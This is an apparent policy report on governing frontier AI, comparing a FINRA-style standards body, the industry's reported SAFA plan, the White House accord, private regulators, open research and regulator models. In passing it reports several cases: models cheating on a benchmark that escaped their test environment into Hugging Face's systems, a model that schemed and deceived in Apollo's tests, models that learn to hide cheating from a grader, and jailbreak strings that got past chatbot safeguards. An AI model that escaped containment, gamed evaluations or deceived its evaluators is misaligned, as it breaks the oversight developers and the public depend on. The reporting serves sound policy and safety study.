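On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a much stronger proposal. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. It could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules for its members. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the body would need a lot of it to hire people those companies also want and to pay for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

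The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any developer with a model that scored above the threshold would count as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it released the model's weights. Other developers would be exempt.

At first, a Frontier Lab would voluntarily submit each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model's hacking skills and knowledge of biological threats, and to look for signs of deception. The labs would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

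The threshold would be difficult to set. In Raschka's comparison of 3 December, the best public closed model scored 368 and the best open-weight model 337. A fixed threshold of 340 would narrowly exempt the open-weight model, but it would cover more developers every few months as scores rose. Hassabis wants the threshold updated regularly instead. If it always stood 20 points below the leader, it would now be 348, and a developer that stayed 31 points behind the leader would never have to take the test. Its models would still be about as strong as those that had needed testing three months earlier.

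### How FINRA makes brokers comply

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. FINRA writes the rules, but it must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which can reject them.

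If a broker makes pointless trades in a client's account to earn commissions, FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records and question its staff. A hearing panel can then fine the broker or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The firm can't avoid this by resigning, because it needs FINRA membership to stay in business. Registrars need their ICANN contracts for a similar reason, but brokers depend on FINRA because of a federal law.

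Courts have also limited what FINRA can do without its supervisor, the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

FINRA has an important advantage that an AI examiner would lack, because every trade has two parties. If a broker falsifies its record of a sale, the other party's record will not match. A training run has no other party, so an examiner who wanted to know whether a developer had shown a model's chain of thought to the grader would have only the developer's own records.

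### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working group has met regularly since July, according to Sina (新浪网).

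The fullest public account of SAFA's tasks is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article summarising The Information's story for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor.

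These jobs are useful. OpenAI already publishes reports of its models' misbehaviour under its own scheme, but another company may count different things as misbehaviour. If both used the same definition, outsiders could compare their records.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members think it has too few resources and want SAFA to add more tests. SAFA's enforcement powers are also unsettled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

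| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposed body | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who has to take part | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first, then every developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| What it examines | Firms' records and conduct | Models, together with federal agencies | Undecided, though it would support outside testers |
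| Penalty for failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | Undecided |

李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. SAFA could include them later if their models passed a threshold that it would set. Microsoft, which helped found the Frontier Model Forum, is not one of the three companies behind the plan.

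Possible leaders include Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, is a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, timetable, tasks and candidates all come from unnamed sources.

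### Why the federal version stalled

The three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight, and for a few weeks they seemed likely to get one. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing the plan.

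The White House drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李 reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed it. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration, which had effectively shelved it by the end of the summer. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

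It's hard to know how much Zuckerberg and Huang mattered, because most of this story also comes from unnamed sources. Their influence is plausible, though, because in May Trump had already put off an order on access to unreleased models, reportedly after calls from other technology leaders.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the news about SAFA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no legal force, although it mentions possible future laws or regulations.

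Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. Suppose a model breaks out of a test network and into another company's computers. The developer's monitoring should detect this, and a separate internal team should check whether the monitoring worked and whether anyone fixed the fault. An outside auditor should then assess the safeguards, and an independent committee of the company's board should read everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

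The voluntary safety accord is close to a one-page management standard. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise to work with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. But the accord contains no common test or pass mark. One company's auditor could spend three months examining training records while another's spent a week interviewing managers, and both companies could say they had kept the promise.

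SAFA could fill that gap by certifying auditors and defining what they have to check. The accord could also make SAFA less likely to succeed. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, so there is now a second forum for SAFA's work, one that includes Meta and Nvidia. The accord also gave politicians a reason to go no further. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

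Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority, so it can't give SAFA the legal backing that FINRA has. But Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Bessent, who knows the FINRA plan well, among its members.

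### Would it shut out smaller developers?

Testing costs take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, testing one model would take 0.01% of a $50 billion company's revenue and 10% of a $50 million company's. Sina (新浪网) cites analysts who fear that compliance costs could become another barrier for small laboratories.

Hassabis's threshold would exempt most small developers, and a body that charged by revenue, as FINRA partly does, could test the rest at fees they could afford.

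The content of the rules is a bigger problem than the fees. Suppose SAFA adopted a seemingly neutral rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a faulty model. The founders could easily comply, but open-weight developers couldn't, because they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The rule might still be right, because people could keep using a faulty model that can't be withdrawn. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the founders had adopted it for safety or to get rid of cheaper competitors, and open-weight developers would have good reason to be suspicious if they had no part in writing it.

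### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually agree legally on how to test a product, because customers benefit when they can compare results, but an agreement to delay releases is much harder to defend.

Members of standards bodies have broken these rules before. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting to keep plastic pipe out of the association's code. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's private status gave the steel companies no immunity from antitrust claims. The IETF limits how many members of its Nominating Committee can come from one employer, which guards against a similar tactic.

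Courts have held that SEC oversight can shield a self-regulator's rules from antitrust claims, but SAFA would have no federal supervisor. It could probably publish tests and certify auditors without much antitrust risk if it let outsiders take part and gave its reasons. The three leading companies would be wise to get an exemption from Congress before using SAFA to coordinate a slowdown, which Hassabis suggests his federal body might do.

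### Meta, Nvidia and China

SAFA could start without Meta because its three founders make the strongest public models. Meta's absence would matter more if SAFA's rules delayed releases, since Meta could offer customers a new model while the founders waited.

Nvidia is also absent from SAFA, and it is hard to think of another private company with as much leverage over developers. They need its chips, and it has already used that need to make foreign cloud companies track where their chips are. If Nvidia supported SAFA, it could in principle ask its customers to accept SAFA's audits too. But that would raise serious antitrust questions and have less effect on Google, which designs its own chips, and Nvidia opposed even the federal plan.

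Both companies later signed the accord, so they don't object to every safety promise. They seem to accept duties that each interprets for itself but resist a common body that could judge them.

No Chinese developer is involved in SAFA. Hassabis's body could at least deny a Chinese company's product access to the American market if its model failed the test, although Americans could still download open weights posted abroad. SAFA can't block access to any market. A Chinese company might still use SAFA's published tests, or seek certification to reassure foreign customers, but certification would require the approval of three American competitors. Nguyen and colleagues expect even America's allies to be reluctant to accept international standards from a body funded by American industry.

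### Ball's competing private regulators

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, had proposed a different arrangement that spring in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license several private bodies rather than one. Each would have to show technical skill and independence from the industry, and would publish its own safety standards. A developer could choose a body, accept yearly audits and receive a certificate.

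In return, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm other people caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful behaviour. The private regulator could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that ignored violations.

Ball's plan gives developers a much clearer reason to comply than SAFA does. If a company expected to lose $50 million a year to lawsuits over misuse, it would pay $10 million for audits that removed the risk. The certificate would be worth much less if the company expected courts to throw those lawsuits out anyway. Protection from lawsuits would also make it harder for victims of misuse to get compensation and give insurers less reason to press developers for caution.

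Competition between regulators could produce better tests, since each would have to persuade both the government and developers that its methods were worth using. It could also produce laxer tests, because a developer that failed one regulator's audit could take its business to another, which would give regulators that depended on audit fees a reason to lower their standards. To prevent this, Ball relies on the threat that a lax regulator would lose its licence. The threat would work only if the government employed people who could tell a weak AI audit from a strong one, and these people are scarce.

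### Who should pay for the rules?

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in July, when a federal body still looked likely, Nguyen and colleagues worried most about companies paying for their own evaluation. They compared this to banks paying agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry ones on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public governors can acquire conflicts of their own.

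One proposal would split the work between different organisations. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it could not take money from AI companies. The companies would instead fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would coordinate the evaluations.

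They would also have each company commit for several years both to providing funding and to giving evaluators access to its models, including those it used only internally, so it couldn't quietly stop one while continuing the other.

Unlike FINRA, an AI evaluator could discover secrets that foreign spies want, such as a new way to attack a power grid. An evaluator with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be an even better target. The proposal would therefore set rules for classified results before the first one appears. A small group of officials with security clearances could pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. The public would get general ratings, and each company would see its own detailed results.

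Their most practical advice is to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one day, because models change quickly and the science of measuring them is immature. SAFA's reported plan to certify auditors fits this advice reasonably well. Its funding and governance look much less promising, since three developers are designing the body that would judge them. The authors don't name anyone who would pay for the standards, so their own funding problem is partly unsolved. Congress is an obvious candidate, but its funding would bring political pressure.

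### Why would the founders obey?

SAFA has one advantage over the institutes and formal standards bodies because its founders are each other's closest competitors. Suppose a month's delay costs each company 4 units, 1 for the tests and 3 from customers who leave for the other two. If all three wait, those customers have nowhere better to go, so the delay costs each company only 1 unit. An agreement between rivals can therefore largely meet the first condition for voluntary authority, which is that complying benefits whoever complies.

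The saving lasts only as long as nobody breaks the agreement. A founding company that released early would take the other two's customers, and all three know this. Developers outside the agreement, some of them only months behind, would soon have the same opportunity.

Each founder would therefore need proof that the others were keeping to the rules, and SAFA could do most to meet the second condition, visibility, by providing it. An auditor with access to training records could find a fault that no customer, and perhaps no government tester, would see. The founders have more reason to admit such auditors if their rivals must do so too. But the accord allows an auditor to report only to the developer's board, which would leave the other founders with no information to act on.

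SAFA would not meet the third condition, which is to supply something developers can't do without. A developer could still train models, sell them and connect them to other companies' software without SAFA's approval. Large customers, insurers or governments could change this by requiring SAFA's certificate.

Neutrality is SAFA's weakest point. The founders would pay for the body, help to choose its leaders and set the threshold for which competitors it covered. Even its respected outsiders would need rules on conflicts of interest. METR reviews AI companies' safety work, so Barnes would be advising the organisation that decides who may do such reviews. The same few companies already control MCP, but a rival that distrusts them can copy the MCP specification and use it without their approval. A rival that copied SAFA's tests would still depend on SAFA for certification.

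## Could open research communities do what the IETF's founders did?

The students and engineers who started the IETF published their protocols and shared working code, and networks around the world adopted both. Many AI researchers also share their work freely, and some of their testing software has become a common standard in a similar way. But the IETF's founders were building the internet, while most open AI researchers work outside the companies that build frontier models. They therefore can't stop a release or see how those companies train their models.

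### A thousand volunteers and a French supercomputer

The nearest thing AI has had to the early IETF was BigScience, an open collaboration that released a language model called BLOOM in July 2022. Hugging Face and a group of French researchers in natural language processing started it with a public grant of time on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. The project had more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). They formed 30 working groups and published the model, the code and a log of what went wrong during training.

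BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training took about 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Volunteers with a public grant could therefore match the training scale of a frontier model from two years earlier.

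The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is the best-known builder of fully open models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) explains that the institute publishes training data and code as well as weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training Ai2's 32-billion-weight model in about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. The table compares this training run with BLOOM's and with an estimate for xAI's Grok 4 by Epoch AI, a research institute.

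| Model | Year | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 1.1 million (A100) | Paid for by public grant |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 246 million (H100) | $490 million |

Grok 4 took about 180 times as many chip-hours to train as Olmo 3, and newer frontier models have probably taken more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough in principle to repeat Olmo 3's 56 days of training in under an hour.

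A strong model doesn't always need such an expensive final run. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the cost of training DeepSeek V3, which came close to the best closed models in December 2024, at $5.6 million, only twice that of Olmo 3. But finding out what works costs far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs for released models. The cost given for Olmo 3 also leaves out another 4.9 million chip-hours that, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its developers used on an American supercomputer to generate training data.

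Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that publishing experiments saves other laboratories from repeating them. That is an advantage, but frontier companies can read Ai2's results without publishing their own. They also have much more money. Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025 for a five-year project. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so Ai2's award would have covered about a day and a half of that spending.

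Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Its board chair told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire later reported that at least ten former staff, including the core of the Olmo team, have joined Microsoft. An engineer who moves from Cisco to a competitor can stay in the same IETF working group, but a researcher who joins Microsoft's model team will probably have to keep most of the new work secret.

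Small open models are still very useful for research. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five more, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) cites the example of Pythia, a 2023 family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Researchers have used versions of Pythia saved during training to study how models memorise text.

Such models could also supply evidence for a training standard. A university team could train two copies of an Olmo model, let the grader read only one copy's chain of thought, and see which copy learned to hide its cheating. A frontier developer could reasonably reply that a much larger model might behave differently, and the university couldn't afford to check.

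Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, argues in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that open research will always set the language people use to understand AI. Lambert's team coined "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", now a standard name for training on tasks that a computer can mark, such as maths problems. But Lambert thinks that fully open methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind.

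### How a test becomes a standard

Shared tests have spread more widely than fully open models. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with answers. GPT-3 got 44% right. Other researchers ran their own models on MMLU because a score means little without others to compare it with. Companies then began quoting their scores in launch announcements, and a company that left its score out risked looking as if it had something to hide. MMLU spread without any organisation telling people to use it because, as in the first game, each new user made it more useful to the next.

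People also need to ask a model the questions and score its answers in the same way. In 2023 one of Meta's LLaMA models scored about 64% on MMLU with the benchmark's original program and 49% with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. The original program checked which of the letters A to D the model rated most likely, while the harness compared the likelihood of whole answers. The harness's maintainers then changed its method to match the original.

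The harness is now common infrastructure. Hundreds of papers have used it, and EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the dozens of organisations that use it internally. BLOOM's builders used 29 of the harness's tasks to help choose parts of their design. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, lists contributors from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Mistral AI and IBM. The harness is much closer to the IETF than Olmo is, because employees of rival companies can improve the same software.

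The UK's AI Security Institute built a similar tool for testing agents, called Inspect, and released it as free software in May 2024. Inspect can give an agent a task and a sealed-off computer, record each step and score the result. METR had its own software for this but began moving to Inspect.

AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a safety test for chatbots. Its first version, in December 2024, used 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime. AI judges mark the responses, and the grade depends mostly on a comparison with reference models. If the reference models gave 100 unacceptable responses, a chatbot with fewer than 50 would get "Very Good" and one with more than 300 would get "Poor". A chatbot graded "Good" is about as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough. AILuminate also doesn't test what an agent could do with several hours and a set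 of hacking tools.

### How tests wear out

A successful test gradually becomes less useful. By March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, and researchers later estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. Once the best models all score around 90%, a one-point difference may depend on which model happens to match the wrong answers in the key. Hugging Face used EleutherAI's harness to run a popular leaderboard of open models, but retired the leaderboard in 2025 as its tests became outdated.

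Published test questions also end up in training data. Suppose a model can answer 80% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It will score 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 86%. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions in the style of a popular arithmetic test, and some models scored several points lower on them. The leading models did almost as well on the new questions, so memorisation doesn't explain every high score.

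Companies can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, before it launched Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high, and anyone who saw only that score would overestimate the model.

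Models have started to attack the tests used to evaluate them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. Epoch has also begun auditing other people's benchmarks, much as an IETF working group might revise a faulty protocol, but developers can still quote a benchmark that fails the audit.

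Keeping questions secret reduces leakage, but it requires a keeper that both developers and the public trust. The secrecy is also incomplete if the model is closed, because the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

### Evaluators who work by invitation

The evaluators METR and Apollo Research belong to neither a government nor an AI company. METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anyone can run such tests on a released model by paying for access, but testing a model before release or reading its hidden reasoning requires the developer's permission.

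OpenAI gave METR access to its o3 model for about three weeks before releasing it in April 2025, but did not show METR the model's reasoning. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered some questions about training. In exchange, METR had less freedom to publish, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR accepted a similar condition from Anthropic, which kept the right to veto METR's review of a risk report.

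In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice, trained the model further and released a later version in which it judged the problem largely fixed. Apollo's test was useful and Anthropic was candid, but the decision remained Anthropic's. A less candid company could have ended the contract and released the early version.

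### Rules that researchers set for one another

Researchers can enforce rules on people who need their approval. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked authors to complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their results, and encouraged them to submit code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to nearly three quarters in a year. But conferences have less power over OpenAI, which can sell a model without their approval, than over young academics, who need conference papers to get jobs. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in its own report, which left out the model's size, training data and methods.

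Staged release began as a company's experiment in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It then released larger versions in steps until November. Two graduate students had published their own copy by August. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but a norm that only one developer follows can't keep a model from the public for long if others can build it.

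Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where a researcher privately tells a company about a flaw and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published. This protects users and puts little burden on the company, which has its own reasons to fix an embarrassing fault.

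The practice is harder to apply when several companies' models share a flaw. In 2023 another team showed that strings of odd characters developed on open-weight models could also get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith testers and a shared centre to pass warnings to every affected developer. Software has had such a centre since 1988, when an American defence agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set it up after a program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet.

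The outsiders' most influential idea has probably been the safety framework, which the group that became METR promoted in 2023. Anthropic adopted one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. But each company can rewrite its own framework, and several have since weakened their commitments. Researchers persuaded the companies to publish frameworks, which is much easier than getting companies to follow them.

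### Open models and their sponsors

Developers of open-weight models have no common body of their own. They use the same hosting sites and much of the same software, but Moonshot, Alibaba, Mistral and Ai2 each decide what to test and when to release. An agreement to test models before release would have the same problem as the second game, because a developer that skipped the tests would reach users first.

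Nvidia has organised two groups that might look like the beginnings of such a body. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, with eight AI companies that would help build an open model. They would train it on Nvidia's cloud service, and Nvidia would base its own Nemotron 4 models on it. The coalition has since grown to 12 companies, none of them Chinese, according to Nvidia's list. The second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, started in July, and its more than 120 organisations contribute tools for securing AI agents.

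Fortune (2026) points out that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales. Axios finds that a company's position on open models generally depends on how it makes money. However, Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, also signed an industry letter supporting open ones that month, while Anthropic had not signed.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader version of this criticism in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that "open" AI can strengthen the largest companies, which still own the computing power and shape the tools that everyone else learns to use. Outside developers then improve a sponsor's product for free and train a workforce to use it.

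The criticism fits a coalition that builds its sponsor's next model on its sponsor's cloud, but that doesn't make the model less useful to others. Cisco also profited from TCP/IP, and the protocol still let customers buy from Cisco's rivals. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in, closed commercial models refused to process the attack logs, so the company used open models on its own computers. But a sponsor that profits from every additional model is poorly suited to run a body that might have to advise against releasing one.

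### What developers need from researchers

Open researchers already do part of a steward's work by writing tests, maintaining the software that runs them and challenging companies' claims. The first condition for voluntary authority is that compliance benefits those who comply. These tests meet that condition when a developer scores well and can use the result to win customers, but usually not when a bad score would require a costly delay.

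The second condition, visibility, depends on the kind of model. Researchers can inspect every stage of Olmo's training, but Olmo isn't a frontier model, and frontier models need inspection most. Researchers can test an open-weight model as harshly as they like once it is released, but by then the developer can't withdraw it. With a closed model, they can see only what the developer allows.

Researchers are more neutral than SAFA or a national institute. Chinese and American teams can run the same harness, which no single company controls. Funding makes this neutrality less secure, since Nvidia provided $77 million of Ai2's $152 million. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may also worry that it won't be invited back.

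The third condition, supplying something that developers can't do without, is the hardest to meet for people who give their work away. A company can copy the harness and ignore advice from the people who built it. Hidden test questions are a partial exception, but only while customers care about the scores.

Companies do need the researchers themselves. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff can stop a project when large numbers of them know about it and oppose it, but a testing standard would need their support at every release, including those that would make many of them richer.

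## Would a regulator, a treaty agency or a network of institutes fit better?

A national regulator is the best fit for limiting the harm that frontier models do to outsiders, because a law can give it access to a model and the power to stop a release. An international agency could apply similar rules internationally, but only if the United States and China gave it access. A network of institutes would be the easiest to build and could include the most countries, but it couldn't make a developer act on its findings.

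People follow internet bodies like the IETF and ICANN because they want to be connected. A developer that holds back a dangerous model mostly protects outsiders, so somebody has to make releasing it worse for the developer than waiting. Aviation, nuclear power and computer security all have institutions that protect outsiders, and the proposals for AI borrow heavily from them.

### An aviation authority for models

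An American airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type if a fault appears later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar system for AI. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation licensed by the government.

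Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of a legislative framework, would have developers hire the independent evaluator themselves. An evaluator that depends on its client for work has a reason to go easy on it, as do auditors who certify companies to ISO standards.

A regulator's power to block models depends heavily on how it is worded. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). If a model completed 30 of 40 practice break-ins, the regulator would have to show that this score meant a billion-dollar attack was imminent, and no existing test can show that. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued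 that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim also saw Anthropic's business interests behind the draft, a suspicion that any company will attract if it helps to write its regulator's powers, whatever its motives.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, so they could look for faults that leave no trace in a finished model, such as a grader that reads the model's chain of thought during training.

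Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer.

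*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, though the strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one public affairs professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

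The FAA generally takes five to nine years to approve a new type of aircraft, while the leading AI developers release new models every few months. The FAA has also struggled to match Boeing's expertise. It let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, and it did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with companies that can pay far more than a government. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers that a government make them.

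An American regulator's power would also stop at the border. Holding back the best American model for 90 days would use up nearly all its lead over the best open-weight model, which is Chinese. Amodei proposes keeping chips and remote computing from China, guarding model weights and trade secrets, and cracking down on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

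Their disagreement depends largely on how hard it is to build superintelligent AI safely, which nobody knows. But a regulator would be worth having even if Lifland is right, because American companies make the strongest models and US law can bind them without a treaty.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. This new agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers used the results.

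Part of the IAEA's work is accounting for nuclear material. A country that has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having nuclear weapons declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count, weigh and film. They aim to detect the loss of about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't seize the material.

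Inspectors couldn't count model weights this way. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A thief could copy it and leave the original in place. An AI agency would have to watch chips and data centres instead, and these would gradually become a less reliable guide to what a developer could build as training methods improved.

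The IAEA also has the least access to the countries with the most weapons. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites that they offer. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect Norway and Kenya thoroughly, but in the United States and China it could inspect only the sites that those governments offered.

Altman has kept asking for international rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to link national and international standards for frontier AI, along with common measurements and incident reports, and called for the United States to lead. Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and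 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would have little effect unless someone could verify compliance in every country with enough chips to exceed it.

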